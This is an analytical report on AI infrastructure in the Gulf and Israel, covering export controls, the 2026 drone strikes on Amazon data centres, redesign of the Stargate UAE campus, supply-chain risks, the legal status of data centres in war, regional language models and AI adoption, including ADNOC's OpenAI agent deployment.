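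American policy on chip sales to China complicates the case for strict control of the Gulf. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that the recipient has adequate security. The exporter must also identify remote users from countries of concern, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A Chinese company that can buy H200s lawfully has less reason to pay a smuggler for them. But the relaxation does not cover the faster Blackwell chips that the new Gulf sites contain.

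Model weights are harder to protect at large sites abroad than at home, because American police and courts cannot protect a building in Abu Dhabi from the Emirati government. The case against foreign sites is weaker for smuggling, because one campus with 1,200 identical racks, an American operator and a resident export-control officer is easier to inspect than hundreds of small resellers, and the known smuggling cases involve traders and shell companies. Remote access is harder to monitor at a large site, since a customer who uses half a percent of the first 200 MW already exceeds the legal limit.

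China's shortage of chips strengthens both arguments. It leaves Gulf buyers with no good alternative to American chips, so Washington is in a strong position to demand audits and location checks. It also makes every GPU outside China more valuable to Chinese developers, which increases the reward for helping them evade those checks.

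## What did the Iran war show about data centres and supplies at risk?

Iranian drones damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and some customer data there was permanently lost. Nearby backup sites also failed. Construction of the Gulf's large AI projects and deliveries of AI chips to the region continued, but the war showed how much of the industry depends on a few cables and one narrow strait.

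### From the first strike to the permanent losses

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which each contain one or more data centres and are meant to back each other up. The UAE region has three zones.

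At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March, objects hit a data centre in one of Amazon's three Emirati cloud zones and started a fire, according to the company's public notices. Firefighters shut off the building's power, including its generators. Amazon expected to recover within hours and advised customers to use the other two zones. About 17 hours later, a second Emirati zone and one in Bahrain lost power within minutes of each other. Amazon then confirmed that drones had struck two of its Emirati sites directly and that another drone had come down near the site in Bahrain. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

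Rented servers, databases and file storage failed, along with the website customers use to control them. The disrupted services in the UAE included Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models from Anthropic and other developers. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports effects on businesses, financial institutions and government bodies. Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026) names three large Emirati banks, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app, among those affected. The failure also reached the customers of software companies that rent from Amazon. One of these companies, Kong, announced an "indefinite outage" of its regional service on 2 April (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026).

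Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. On 2 March it expected repairs to take at least a day, and on 30 April it expected them to take several months. By then a second Bahraini zone had failed, taking the whole region offline. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, days after warning American companies. On 15 September Amazon gave up on data stored only in Bahrain or only in the first Emirati zone, though most customers had moved in time. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, Amazon still listed both regions as disrupted and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

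Some public accounts of the damage are unreliable. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page from a company that monitors cloud failures, marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, nine days before Amazon declared the region unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports a claim by Iranian state media that a later attack "destroyed" the Bahrain site. Amazon's notices mention damage across several zones but not the destruction of the site.

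### Why the spare sites failed together

Availability zones protect customers against accidents, which rarely disable two sites at once. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least two is then:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = about 0.03%

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a hostile state attacks the region that year, and that an attack would hit two zones. The risk rises to at least 5 percent, more than 160 times the earlier figure. These percentages are only examples, but they show why it matters whether failures are independent. Fires in separate buildings are mostly unrelated, but a drone strike on one building is a reason to expect strikes on others.

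Amazon designed its file storage, S3, to survive the loss of any one zone. S3 survived the first loss on 1 March but began to fail when a second zone went down. A simple version of such a system splits a file into two halves, then stores one half in each of two zones and the sum of the halves in a third. Rebuilding the file takes any two of the three pieces. Amazon's method is more complicated but has the same limit.

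The strikes came 17 hours apart, although Christian calls them simultaneous. Because of the gap, customers who followed Amazon's first advice and rebuilt their service in the second zone lost it again the next morning. Others found servers scarce in the surviving zones, where Amazon had warned that demand could mean longer waits. Moving to Bahrain would not have helped either, because a backup site has to be beyond the reach of the same war. Amazon recommended Europe, the United States or Asia-Pacific.

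| Where the customer's service runs | If one zone is lost | If the whole region is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One zone | Stops if that zone is hit; data may be lost | Stops; data may be lost |
| Several zones in one region | Continues | Stops; data may be lost |
| One region, with backups far away | Continues, or restarts from a backup | Customer rebuilds elsewhere and loses anything newer than the last backup |
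| Two distant regions at once | Continues | Continues if the second region has enough capacity |

The experience of MongoDB, a large Amazon customer, is consistent with the table. In March, its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) told users that databases spread over several regions might see little or no effect. By April, customers with data only in Bahrain could not move it, back it up or restore it. The region's first zone had failed on 2 March, which gave them about a month to act. That is enough for most companies, but copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days, even without interruptions.

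If a developer keeps a copy of an AI model's weights on another continent, the model will survive the destruction of a data centre, though each extra copy also gives thieves another opportunity to steal it. The roughly 86,000 GPUs that would fill the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi have no such backup, because hardly anyone keeps that many idle in reserve. After a successful strike, a hospital could probably keep its AI service by sending requests to Europe, but a large training run would have to wait for other GPUs.

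Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers often have to keep their data inside the country, and Christian points out that they could not legally move it to a working cloud region elsewhere. Governments could allow encrypted backups abroad. Estonia already keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the servers protection similar to an embassy's. A small state without distant territory has few other ways to keep its records both under its control and out of missile range.

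### The threat to Stargate UAE and the redesign

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked during the war. Its location had not been public until then.

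Iranian officials have since repeated such threats. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in October that data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables could become targets if the war resumed. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* reports that he later predicted in a CNN interview that attacks on American-built data centres in the region would cause a crisis worse than that of 1929. The article finds no support for this prediction. It is also unlikely because the Gulf projects under construction in October would use little more than 1 percent of the electricity that data centres worldwide are expected to need in 2030.

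Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first strikes. In September six people told Reuters that the government was revising its plans for the campus, and four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and space inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE has mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, far from the original site in the flat desert. Sources also described interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

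G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review. This is consistent with the sources' expectation that the first gigawatt would go ahead at its original site with some added protection. The larger changes concern the remaining 4 GW, where little work was under way. Khaleej Times reported that the Emirati ambassador in Washington had already promised in May to "harden what needs hardening".

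Each of these measures leaves a gap. Thick concrete can stop a small warhead, but all the electricity that enters an underground hall turns into heat, so much of the cooling equipment has to stay on the surface. Interceptors can run out during a long attack. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, notes in UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on data centers and cables in the region* that an attacker does not need to destroy the servers, because a data centre also stops without power, cooling or a network. Backup generators would help after a strike on the grid, but not in a case like Amazon's on 1 March, when the fire was in the building and the firefighters had to switch them off.

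### What dispersal would cost

Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the campus's cost or schedule, but a rough cost estimate is possible. About a third of a rack's cost pays for land, building, power and cooling. Dispersal mainly affects that third, because GPUs cost the same wherever they stand. Zanon points out that every additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling. The estimate assumes that this duplication and the protective building work would raise that third by 30 to 50 percent, making the whole project 10 to 17 percent more expensive. For 4 GW at the $32 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt used earlier, this would add about $13 billion to $33 billion, excluding air defences.

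The effect on training depends on the size of the sites and the links between them. Four sites of 1 GW would each match Colossus 2, so a developer could fit a very large run into one of them. With forty sites of 100 MW, the developer would have to spread such a run across several.

Suppose two sites each hold full copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and exchange their averaged corrections once per round. By the ring formula given earlier, each site sends 810 GB:

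- at 10 terabits per second: 810 ÷ 1,250 GB/s = about 0.65 seconds
- at 1 terabit per second: 810 ÷ 125 GB/s = about 6.5 seconds

If the GPUs calculate for ten seconds in each round and must wait during the exchange, they are idle 6 percent of the time with the faster link and 39 percent with the slower one. Distances within the UAE add only a few milliseconds. A single modern pair of optical fibres can carry 10 terabits per second, so the UAE could avoid most of the slowdown by paying for fast links, though those links would need protection too.

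Dispersing a campus across several sites limits what one successful attack can destroy, although it does not make it harder for a drone to hit one of them. It can also allow training to continue after an attack. If each site holds complete copies of the model, the surviving sites can resume from the last saved state, though more slowly. A network of 1 GW sites would keep much of that benefit at modest extra cost. Dividing the campus further would mainly help inference.

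### Helium, gas, shipping and cables

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Gulf, and Qatar's entire coast is on the Gulf. Before the war, Qatar produced roughly a third of the world's helium. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers while etching circuits into them, because it carries heat well and does not react with other materials. Few gases can replace it in the most demanding steps.

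Qatar extracts its helium from natural gas, most of which it cools into a liquid and exports by tanker. If the tankers stop, the storage tanks fill up, the gas plants have to slow down, and helium production falls. Sending the helium out by lorry would therefore solve only part of the problem. Shipping containers keep liquid helium cold for a little over a month, so they can't be used to store large amounts for long. Chip factories keep some stock, recycle part of what they use and can bid for American helium. They would probably outbid most other buyers, since helium is a small share of the price of an AI chip.

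Taiwan's chip production also depends on gas for electricity. Taiwan generates more than 40 percent of its electricity from imported gas, and before the war it bought between a quarter and a third of that gas from Qatar, so Qatari gas supplied roughly a tenth of the island's power or slightly more. Taiwan stores only enough gas for a week or two. It can buy gas from Australia or the United States at a higher price if ships are available, and its government would probably ration other users before cutting off TSMC.

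The strait remained dangerous in October. Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed attacks on four commercial ships there and said mines had damaged three more. Nobody could independently verify these claims. Oil reached $113.40 a barrel.

The war is unlikely to have caused a collapse in chip output. Reports on the Gulf's AI projects describe delayed building supplies and more expensive insurance, but no GPU shortage caused by the war. The first chips for the Abu Dhabi campus arrived by May, Humain's AMD system was running by the end of August, and Nvidia offered Humain new deliveries in October. These quantities are too small relative to world production to show whether output fell by a few percent, and some of the chips may have left the factory before the war.

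Israeli production is directly exposed to missiles, but frontier AI depends on it less than on Taiwan's. A missile that hit Nvidia's Israeli offices would mainly delay future products. Designers can keep copies of their files abroad and work from there. A long call-up of army reservists could do more harm than damage to a building, because their replacements would need years of experience. Damage to Intel's factory in Kiryat Gat or to Tower would hurt customers sooner, though most could turn to other plants. None of the reports of damaged technology sites cited here mentions an Israeli chip factory.

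The Gulf's own data centres also need gas. The UAE is building a 1 GW gas-fired power station specifically for them, according to Zanon. Part of the country's gas comes from Qatar through an undersea pipeline that avoids the strait but depends on Qatari gas plants within easy range of Iran.

The data centres serve foreign customers through undersea cables. UA.News, citing the research firm TeleGeography, reports that cables in the Red Sea provide more than 90 percent of the capacity between Europe and Asia. In February 2024, a cargo ship disabled by a missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement allied with Iran, apparently broke three of them by dragging its anchor. Two more broke near Jeddah in September 2025 for unknown reasons, which slowed the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Repair ships need permits and guarantees of safety, which are hard to get in a war zone.

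A broken cable could cut the Abu Dhabi campus off from many of the people it hopes to serve, who make up half of the world's population. It would also slow the copying of data to Europe just when customers needed it, though it would barely disturb a training run inside one site. New land routes may help. In September 2026 Iraq agreed to let the Qatari telecoms company Ooredoo carry Gulf data to Europe across its territory. Microsoft plans to invest more than $400 million in sea and land connections in the Middle East by 2030.

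### When a data centre is a lawful target

A commercial data centre is normally a civilian building, and attacking it on purpose is unlawful. It can lose that protection if an armed force uses it. The usual test comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the First Additional Protocol, and has two parts:

- the building makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use;
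- destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but states widely accept this test as customary law, which binds them anyway. Even when a building meets the test, the attacker must take feasible steps to spare civilians and must call off a strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain.

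Iran justified the Bahrain strike by saying that the site handled work for the American military, according to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026), an anonymous account that deserves some caution. The general claim is plausible, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* notes that the American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. But that cloud covers much of the world, and there is no public evidence that this work ran in the damaged buildings. If it did, the military could probably have moved it to another region quickly, so destroying the site would have brought Iran only a small or brief advantage. The harm to banks and payments was large. On the public evidence, Iran's case looks weak, although a court would judge its commanders on what they could reasonably have known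 at the time.

Lawyers disagree about how to count lost data. The Tallinn Manual, a leading study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts concluded that data is not an "object" in the legal sense. The Red Cross has argued that essential civilian data needs the same protection as paper files. In a drone strike the building and servers are objects, so the dispute is about whether an attacker also has to weigh the loss of the records inside, such as those bank customers need to get at their savings.

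Rezaei's threats rest on a different argument. According to Ajker Patrika, he said that no arrangement could allow attacks on Iran's economic lifelines while sparing the economic infrastructure that enables those attacks. Most states reject the idea that economic value alone makes something a military target. Iran's lawyers could point to the United States, which takes a broader view and has treated industries that pay for an enemy's war, such as oil, as legitimate targets. A data centre that mainly serves foreign companies would be a doubtful target even on the American view, because its income does little for the host's army.

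Stargate UAE could become a harder case. Being near an air base does not make it a lawful target, but an attack on the base could lawfully damage it if the harm was not excessive. If Emirati forces used the cluster for military operations, at least the halls they used could become lawful targets. Moving military data to separate mountain sites would therefore give the other halls legal as well as physical protection. Placing interceptors beside the data centre may weaken that legal protection, because an air-defence battery is a military target that an attacker could lawfully aim at. The UAE may reasonably decide that the interceptors are worth that risk, because Iran has shown little sign of choosing its targets by their legal status.

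### What investors did before and after the strikes

Investors had a clear warning in June 2025, when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran attacked an American base in Qatar. *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025), an article in the Polish business newspaper Parkiet, quotes Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, criticising the plan to build the largest data centres within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles. He proposed that American companies building there pay $3 billion a year towards their defence, a tenth of the price of Stargate UAE. The White House said that Trump remained fully committed to the deals, and the companies went ahead.

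The strikes of 2026 affected the cost of construction more than the amount of it. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Tahir Gok, the data-centre consultant, said that at the beginning of the year he would have called the Middle East one of the most robust markets, a couple of steps ahead of Europe in growth. By October he advised waiting to see what happened. Not every cost increase is due to the war, since the estimate for Stargate UAE had already risen by half before the first drone attack.

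Continued construction is weak evidence of investors' confidence, because an owner who has already paid for half a data centre may sensibly finish it even if they would not start it today. New commitments are more informative, and the evidence on them is mixed. OpenAI's lease in Abu Dhabi remained unsigned, although nobody has shown that the war was the reason. The UAE's support for the American campaign, meanwhile, helped it win easier access to chips.

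Saudi Arabia faced a similar test on 10 October, when a Houthi attack on Riyadh's King Khalid International Airport killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300. The kingdom then postponed its main investment conference, the Future Investment Initiative, from 26–29 October to the following year. Its organisers credit the annual event with $250 billion in agreements and pledges since it began. Days after the postponement, Humain and Nvidia announced their plan for up to 84 MW, The National reports. The attack evidently did not deter Nvidia, but Nvidia is mainly selling the chips, and the unnamed American client would take on more of the risk by signing.

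Iran is now trying to frighten the funders of these projects as well as their builders. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of its parliament, warned governments, funds and firms in the region to give no "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. He announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish any that provided them. Abu Dhabi's state funds and companies provide all four, so they can hardly comply without abandoning the campus. Foreign tenants have more freedom because they can rent elsewhere. Egypt is already competing for them, and two companies have committed an initial $400 million to data centres there.

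## What do these states do with AI as researchers and as users?

Of the four states, the UAE publishes the strongest language models, but its best is well behind the leading American models. Saudi Arabia and Qatar concentrate on Arabic, and Israel's developers are small or have published little. All four therefore use American models for demanding work, which in Abu Dhabi now includes planning oil fields. Police forces and armies in the region also use AI, and there is only one well-documented case of an American supplier's terms of use limiting that use.

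### The UAE's best model

On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, released K2-Horizon, a family of six language models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights. *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes the smallest as suitable for watches and glasses and the largest as a model for demanding business work. The largest is a mixture of experts, which means that it uses only a few of its many specialised parts, about 23 billion weights in total, to process each token. It therefore needs little computation for its size, though all 375 billion weights still have to fit in memory.

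The institute trained the models on servers with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs each, according to its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active weight and token. For the largest model, that gives:

6 × 23.6 billion weights × 17.3 trillion tokens = about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

By the same rule, Meta used more than fifteen times as much computation for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The estimate for K2-Horizon leaves out reinforcement learning, failed attempts and the generation of roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text, so the actual total was higher. It was still small compared with the Gulf's building plans. At 40 percent efficiency, the 86,000 or so Blackwell GPUs that would fill the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could do the estimated 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. A UAE institute could train a much larger model on a modest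 share of the campus, if the American tenants left that much capacity free.

The table uses the institute's own figures to compare the largest K2-Horizon model with the best of four rival open-weight models and the best of three closed American models. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | K2-Horizon | Best open-weight rival | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (GDPval-AA, Elo points) | 1,441 | 1,498 (GLM-5.2) | 1,584 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
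| Multi-step use of software tools (Toolathlon-Verified) | 65.3 | 59.9 (GLM-5.2) | 71.6 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | 77.9 (GLM-5.2) | 80.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0 | 41.1 (GLM-5.2) | 41.3 (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Research physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 20.9 (GLM-5.2) | 22.9 (GPT-5.6 Terra) |

Elo points come from comparing two models' work on the same task. A gap of 143 points means that a judge would prefer K2-Horizon's work to Claude Sonnet 5's about 30 percent of the time. That result is respectable for a university, but the closed models in the table are not their makers' strongest. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day K2-Horizon came out. That model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 53 points in September.

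Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives K2-Horizon 31 points in late October, above the median of 18 for comparable open-weight models. The model's 22-point gap to the leaders is approximate because the two scores may come from different versions of the tests. Artificial Analysis changes its tests every few months and was using version 5.0 by early November, according to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*.

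The institute's own report compares Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has only 27 billion weights, with the 32-billion-weight K2-Horizon model. But Qwen3.8 also beats the 375-billion-weight one on six of the nine tests they share, including Terminal-Bench (79.8 to 70.2). A company that simply wants the best free model for its own servers would probably choose the Chinese one.

K2-Horizon does better at avoiding wrong answers, because it usually declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it answers 23 percent of the questions correctly, against 45.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The published rates imply that it gives a wrong answer to about 19 percent of all questions, against 49 percent for Terra. An official who checks every answer would want the American model, but K2-Horizon might be safer for one who cannot check them, though it would help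 less often.

### What a fully open release adds

Most developers of "open" models publish only the weights. The institute also promised to publish the training data and code, but Cornelißen (2026) found in *K2 Horizon* that the data was still missing the day after the launch. By November, the institute's report listed 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions of the models and the logs of 58 training runs.

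The logs include training failures, which companies rarely describe. Late in the first phase of the largest model's training, its error jumped from about 0.9 to 18. When engineers restarted from the latest saved copy, the jump recurred at almost the same step. They got past it only by going back about 3,500 steps. Another university with its own GPUs can use the logs to study what went wrong, which it could not do with the finished model alone.

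Researchers can also make fairer comparisons. The institute trained two of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens of text. One has 32 billion weights, all of them active, and the other has 36 billion, of which about 4 billion are active. Their scores differed by only a few points. Since the training text was the same, the result is good evidence that the second design loses little performance while using less computation, and any developer can use it.

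K2-Horizon is openly released, but its development relied on Chinese models. The institute built the smaller K2-Horizon models to the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3, and used two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to generate most of the examples for the final fine-tuning. Months earlier, WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026) had called K2 Think V2, a related reasoning model with 70 billion weights, "fully sovereign" and said it used only data the institute had curated. K2-Horizon is sovereign in the narrower sense that the UAE can keep running and changing it whatever the Chinese or US government decides.

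### Models for Arabic

Little of the text on the internet is in Arabic, and most of that is in the formal written language. People speak dialects that differ a good deal from it and from each other. The first Jais model, which G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras released in 2023, had only 72 billion Arabic tokens to train on. Its developers went through them 1.6 times and added 279 billion tokens of English and computer code so that the model could learn general skills from those as well. Jais 2, released in December 2025, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and anyone can download both.

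The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) has kept its Falcon models small. In January 2026 it released Falcon-H1 Arabic in versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters (TII, 2026). The 7-billion version scored 71.5 percent on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM 7B and Qatar's Fanar-1-9B. The largest scored 75.4 percent, ahead of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. This is good evidence that the Falcon models are efficient, but weak evidence of how they compare with frontier models, because Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and TII helped to set up the leaderboard.

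TII has also tried to cover the local dialect. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reports that Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model from October, scored 84.8 percent on Alyah, a test of Emirati Arabic. TII both trained the model and wrote the test, so an outside panel of Emirati speakers would be a better judge.

Another small Falcon model, H1R 7B, is designed for reasoning. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that TII fine-tuned it on up to 256 H100s, whereas Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1. TII (2026) announced a score of 88.1 percent on a 2024 American school mathematics competition. This score cannot show how far H1R is behind the best models, because they now solve nearly all problems of this kind and the competition's problems had been public for almost two years.

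The Saudi government's data and AI authority started developing the language model ALLaM, which Humain later took over. Its developers trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 4 trillion tokens of English text, then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English, and published the weights. Humain Chat, an app for the Saudi public, has used a 34-billion-parameter version since August 2025. Humain calls this version the best model made for Arabic, based largely on its own evaluations.

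TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, argues in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* that models trained mainly on English often miss nuance and context in Arabic. This was clearly true of early models. It is unclear whether a Falcon model now handles an Emirati complaint letter better than GPT-6 Astra does, because TII's published comparisons are with models of modest size. The case for the small Falcon models is stronger on cost and control. A clinic can run one on its own computer, without sending patients' words abroad, and adapt it to its patients' dialect.

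The Arabic data and tests may stay useful longer than the models. Once both are public, an American or Chinese developer can train on the data or use the tests to find mistakes in its own models. Arabic speakers still benefit, though the Gulf institute gets less of the credit.

### Israel's developers

AI21 Labs, founded in Tel Aviv in 2017, is the best-known Israeli developer of language models. Its Jamba models use mostly Mamba layers, with some transformer layers in between. A standard transformer layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work, but the summary can lose details. AI21 published the first Jamba model in March 2024, and TII later chose a similar mixture of the two designs for Falcon-H1.

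AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large has 398 billion weights, 94 billion of them active, and the company lets outsiders download it. In 2024 AI21 reported that the model scored 36.9 percent on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would score 25 percent. On the hardest subset of GPQA, K2-Horizon scores 87.3 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 91.1. AI21 has since updated Jamba, but it sells the model mainly as an inexpensive way for companies to process long documents and does not claim to lead on difficult reasoning.

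Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who grew up partly in Jerusalem, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. The company said at the start that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so there is no model to test. The Tel Aviv office lets Israeli researchers do frontier research at home, but the company is American, and the Israeli state has no special claim on what it makes.

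Smaller Israeli groups publish useful models. Lightricks, in Jerusalem, releases the weights of its LTX video generators. Dicta, a non-profit, makes open Hebrew models by further training foreign ones, including Mistral's. This is a cheap way to get the kind of national model that the head of Israel's AI directorate wants, but Israel would need new releases from foreign developers to keep it up to date.

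### How many people use AI?

Microsoft and Anthropic rank AI use in the UAE, Qatar, Israel and Saudi Arabia quite differently. In a January 2026 report, Microsoft ranked the UAE first in the world. It estimated that 64 percent of working-age people there had used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, compared with 38 percent in Qatar, 36 percent in Israel, 28 percent in the United States and about 26 percent in Saudi Arabia. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymous usage records from its own products, adjusted for its market share, internet access and population.

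Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. In September 2025 Israel ranked first, with a share of use seven times its share of that population, and no Gulf state was in the top five.

Suppose two countries have 100 working-age people each. In one, 64 people ask an AI model one question a week. In the other, 36 people ask five each. The first country leads on Microsoft's measure, 64 percent to 36, but the second leads on Anthropic's, 180 questions to 64. Israel's lead on Anthropic's measure is probably due largely to its many programmers, who use Claude heavily. In the UAE, most residents are foreigners who came to work, and the government promotes AI in schools and offices, so a high share of occasional users is plausible.

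The two sets of figures cannot be averaged or added. Microsoft estimates how many people use any product of this kind, while Anthropic counts the use of one product, which may be much more popular in some countries than in others. The figures also cover different months. Neither company measures whether the use was beneficial.

Employers' figures have the same weakness. In WAM's *ADNOC, Masdar, XRG, Microsoft to advance AI for energy, energy for AI* (2025), the oil company ADNOC reported that more than 40,000 employees had completed AI training, that over 90 percent used the tools, and that this gained more than 70,000 hours a month. If all 40,000 shared the gain, each would get about 1.75 hours a month, which is useful but much less impressive than the 90 percent figure. MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees to work with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their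 own.

### OpenAI's models in an oil company

Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* reports that ADNOC is to be the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents, under a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 of 2 November 2026. ADNOC is to start with two applications.

One AI system plans how to develop a whole oil field. At present, ADNOC's geologists, plant engineers and economists do their studies one after another. Suppose two reservoirs could produce 70,000 and 60,000 barrels a day but share a plant that can process only 100,000. If each reservoir is planned separately, the conflict appears only when the plant engineers start work, and some of the earlier planning is wasted. A joint plan would include the plant's limit from the start and cut back the less profitable reservoir. ADNOC's fields have thousands of wells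 and hundreds of surface facilities, so a team can't compare all the combinations by hand. The company expects to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months.

The other application values oil while it is still underground. Agents will continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and margins, and estimate how a decision at the well would affect refining, shipping and sales. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers cybersecurity, staff training and the joint development of further tools.

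ADNOC said its staff "will retain oversight of consequential decisions", in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said at the energy conference where the parties signed that AI had to serve people (Gulf News, *ADNOC partners with OpenAI and G42 to revolutionize energy sector with AI*, 2026). The public accounts do not define "consequential". Approving a new field surely qualifies, but a small change in output at each of a thousand wells might not, even though the changes together could matter as much.

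Speed also makes oversight harder. If the system produces a plan in an afternoon and the engineers have a week to approve it, they can check its main assumptions and little else. ADNOC could test the system on fields whose history the company already knows, or have a separate team plan one field in ten the old way. Without such a check, the engineers would gradually lose the practice they need to notice a bad plan.

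The Abu Dhabi government divides work between people and AI in a similar way in its project with OpenAI on food-import rules. The models will help with routine permit checks, while officials make the final decisions and are accountable for them, according to UA.News' *Adnoc to deploy OpenAI frontier AI under G42 deal*. Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments.

The models will run on computers inside the UAE, which helps keep data about oil reserves in the country. But OpenAI controls the weights and can withdraw or change a version, and the US government could order it to do so, as it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models in June 2026. This dependence is not new. ADNOC developed its earlier system for studying reservoirs, ENERGYai, with G42's help, and JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, reported that the system would use Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models.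 Microsoft is also developing agents with ADNOC, but a second American supplier protects ADNOC only against a commercial dispute, because a US government order could apply to both suppliers.

K2-Horizon would be a useful backup for ADNOC, and the UAE's own research may be more useful to the company in that role than as a product. The model's largest version takes up 758 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, and its licence lets ADNOC use it indefinitely. It scores lower than the smaller GPT-5.6 models on a test of office automation (25.3 against 33.5 for Luna) but higher on a test of bank customer service. If ADNOC switched to it, it would lose some quality and have to rebuild the connections between its data and the agents. Switching would be much easier if ADNOC kept a second version of the system running on the open model from the start.

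### Cameras, phone records and military targets

Gulf governments were using AI to watch public places well before they bought chatbots. In 2018 Dubai's police launched Oyoon, a camera network with facial recognition, and credited it with helping to arrest more than 300 suspects in its first year. Qatar connected more than 15,000 cameras to one control centre for the 2022 football World Cup. Saudi Arabia uses image analysis to manage crowds during the pilgrimage to Mecca, where crushes have killed thousands of people. The authorities present these systems as tools against crime and accidents. Human rights groups object that governments can use the same cameras to track their critics, and that nobody independent of the state can check whether they do.

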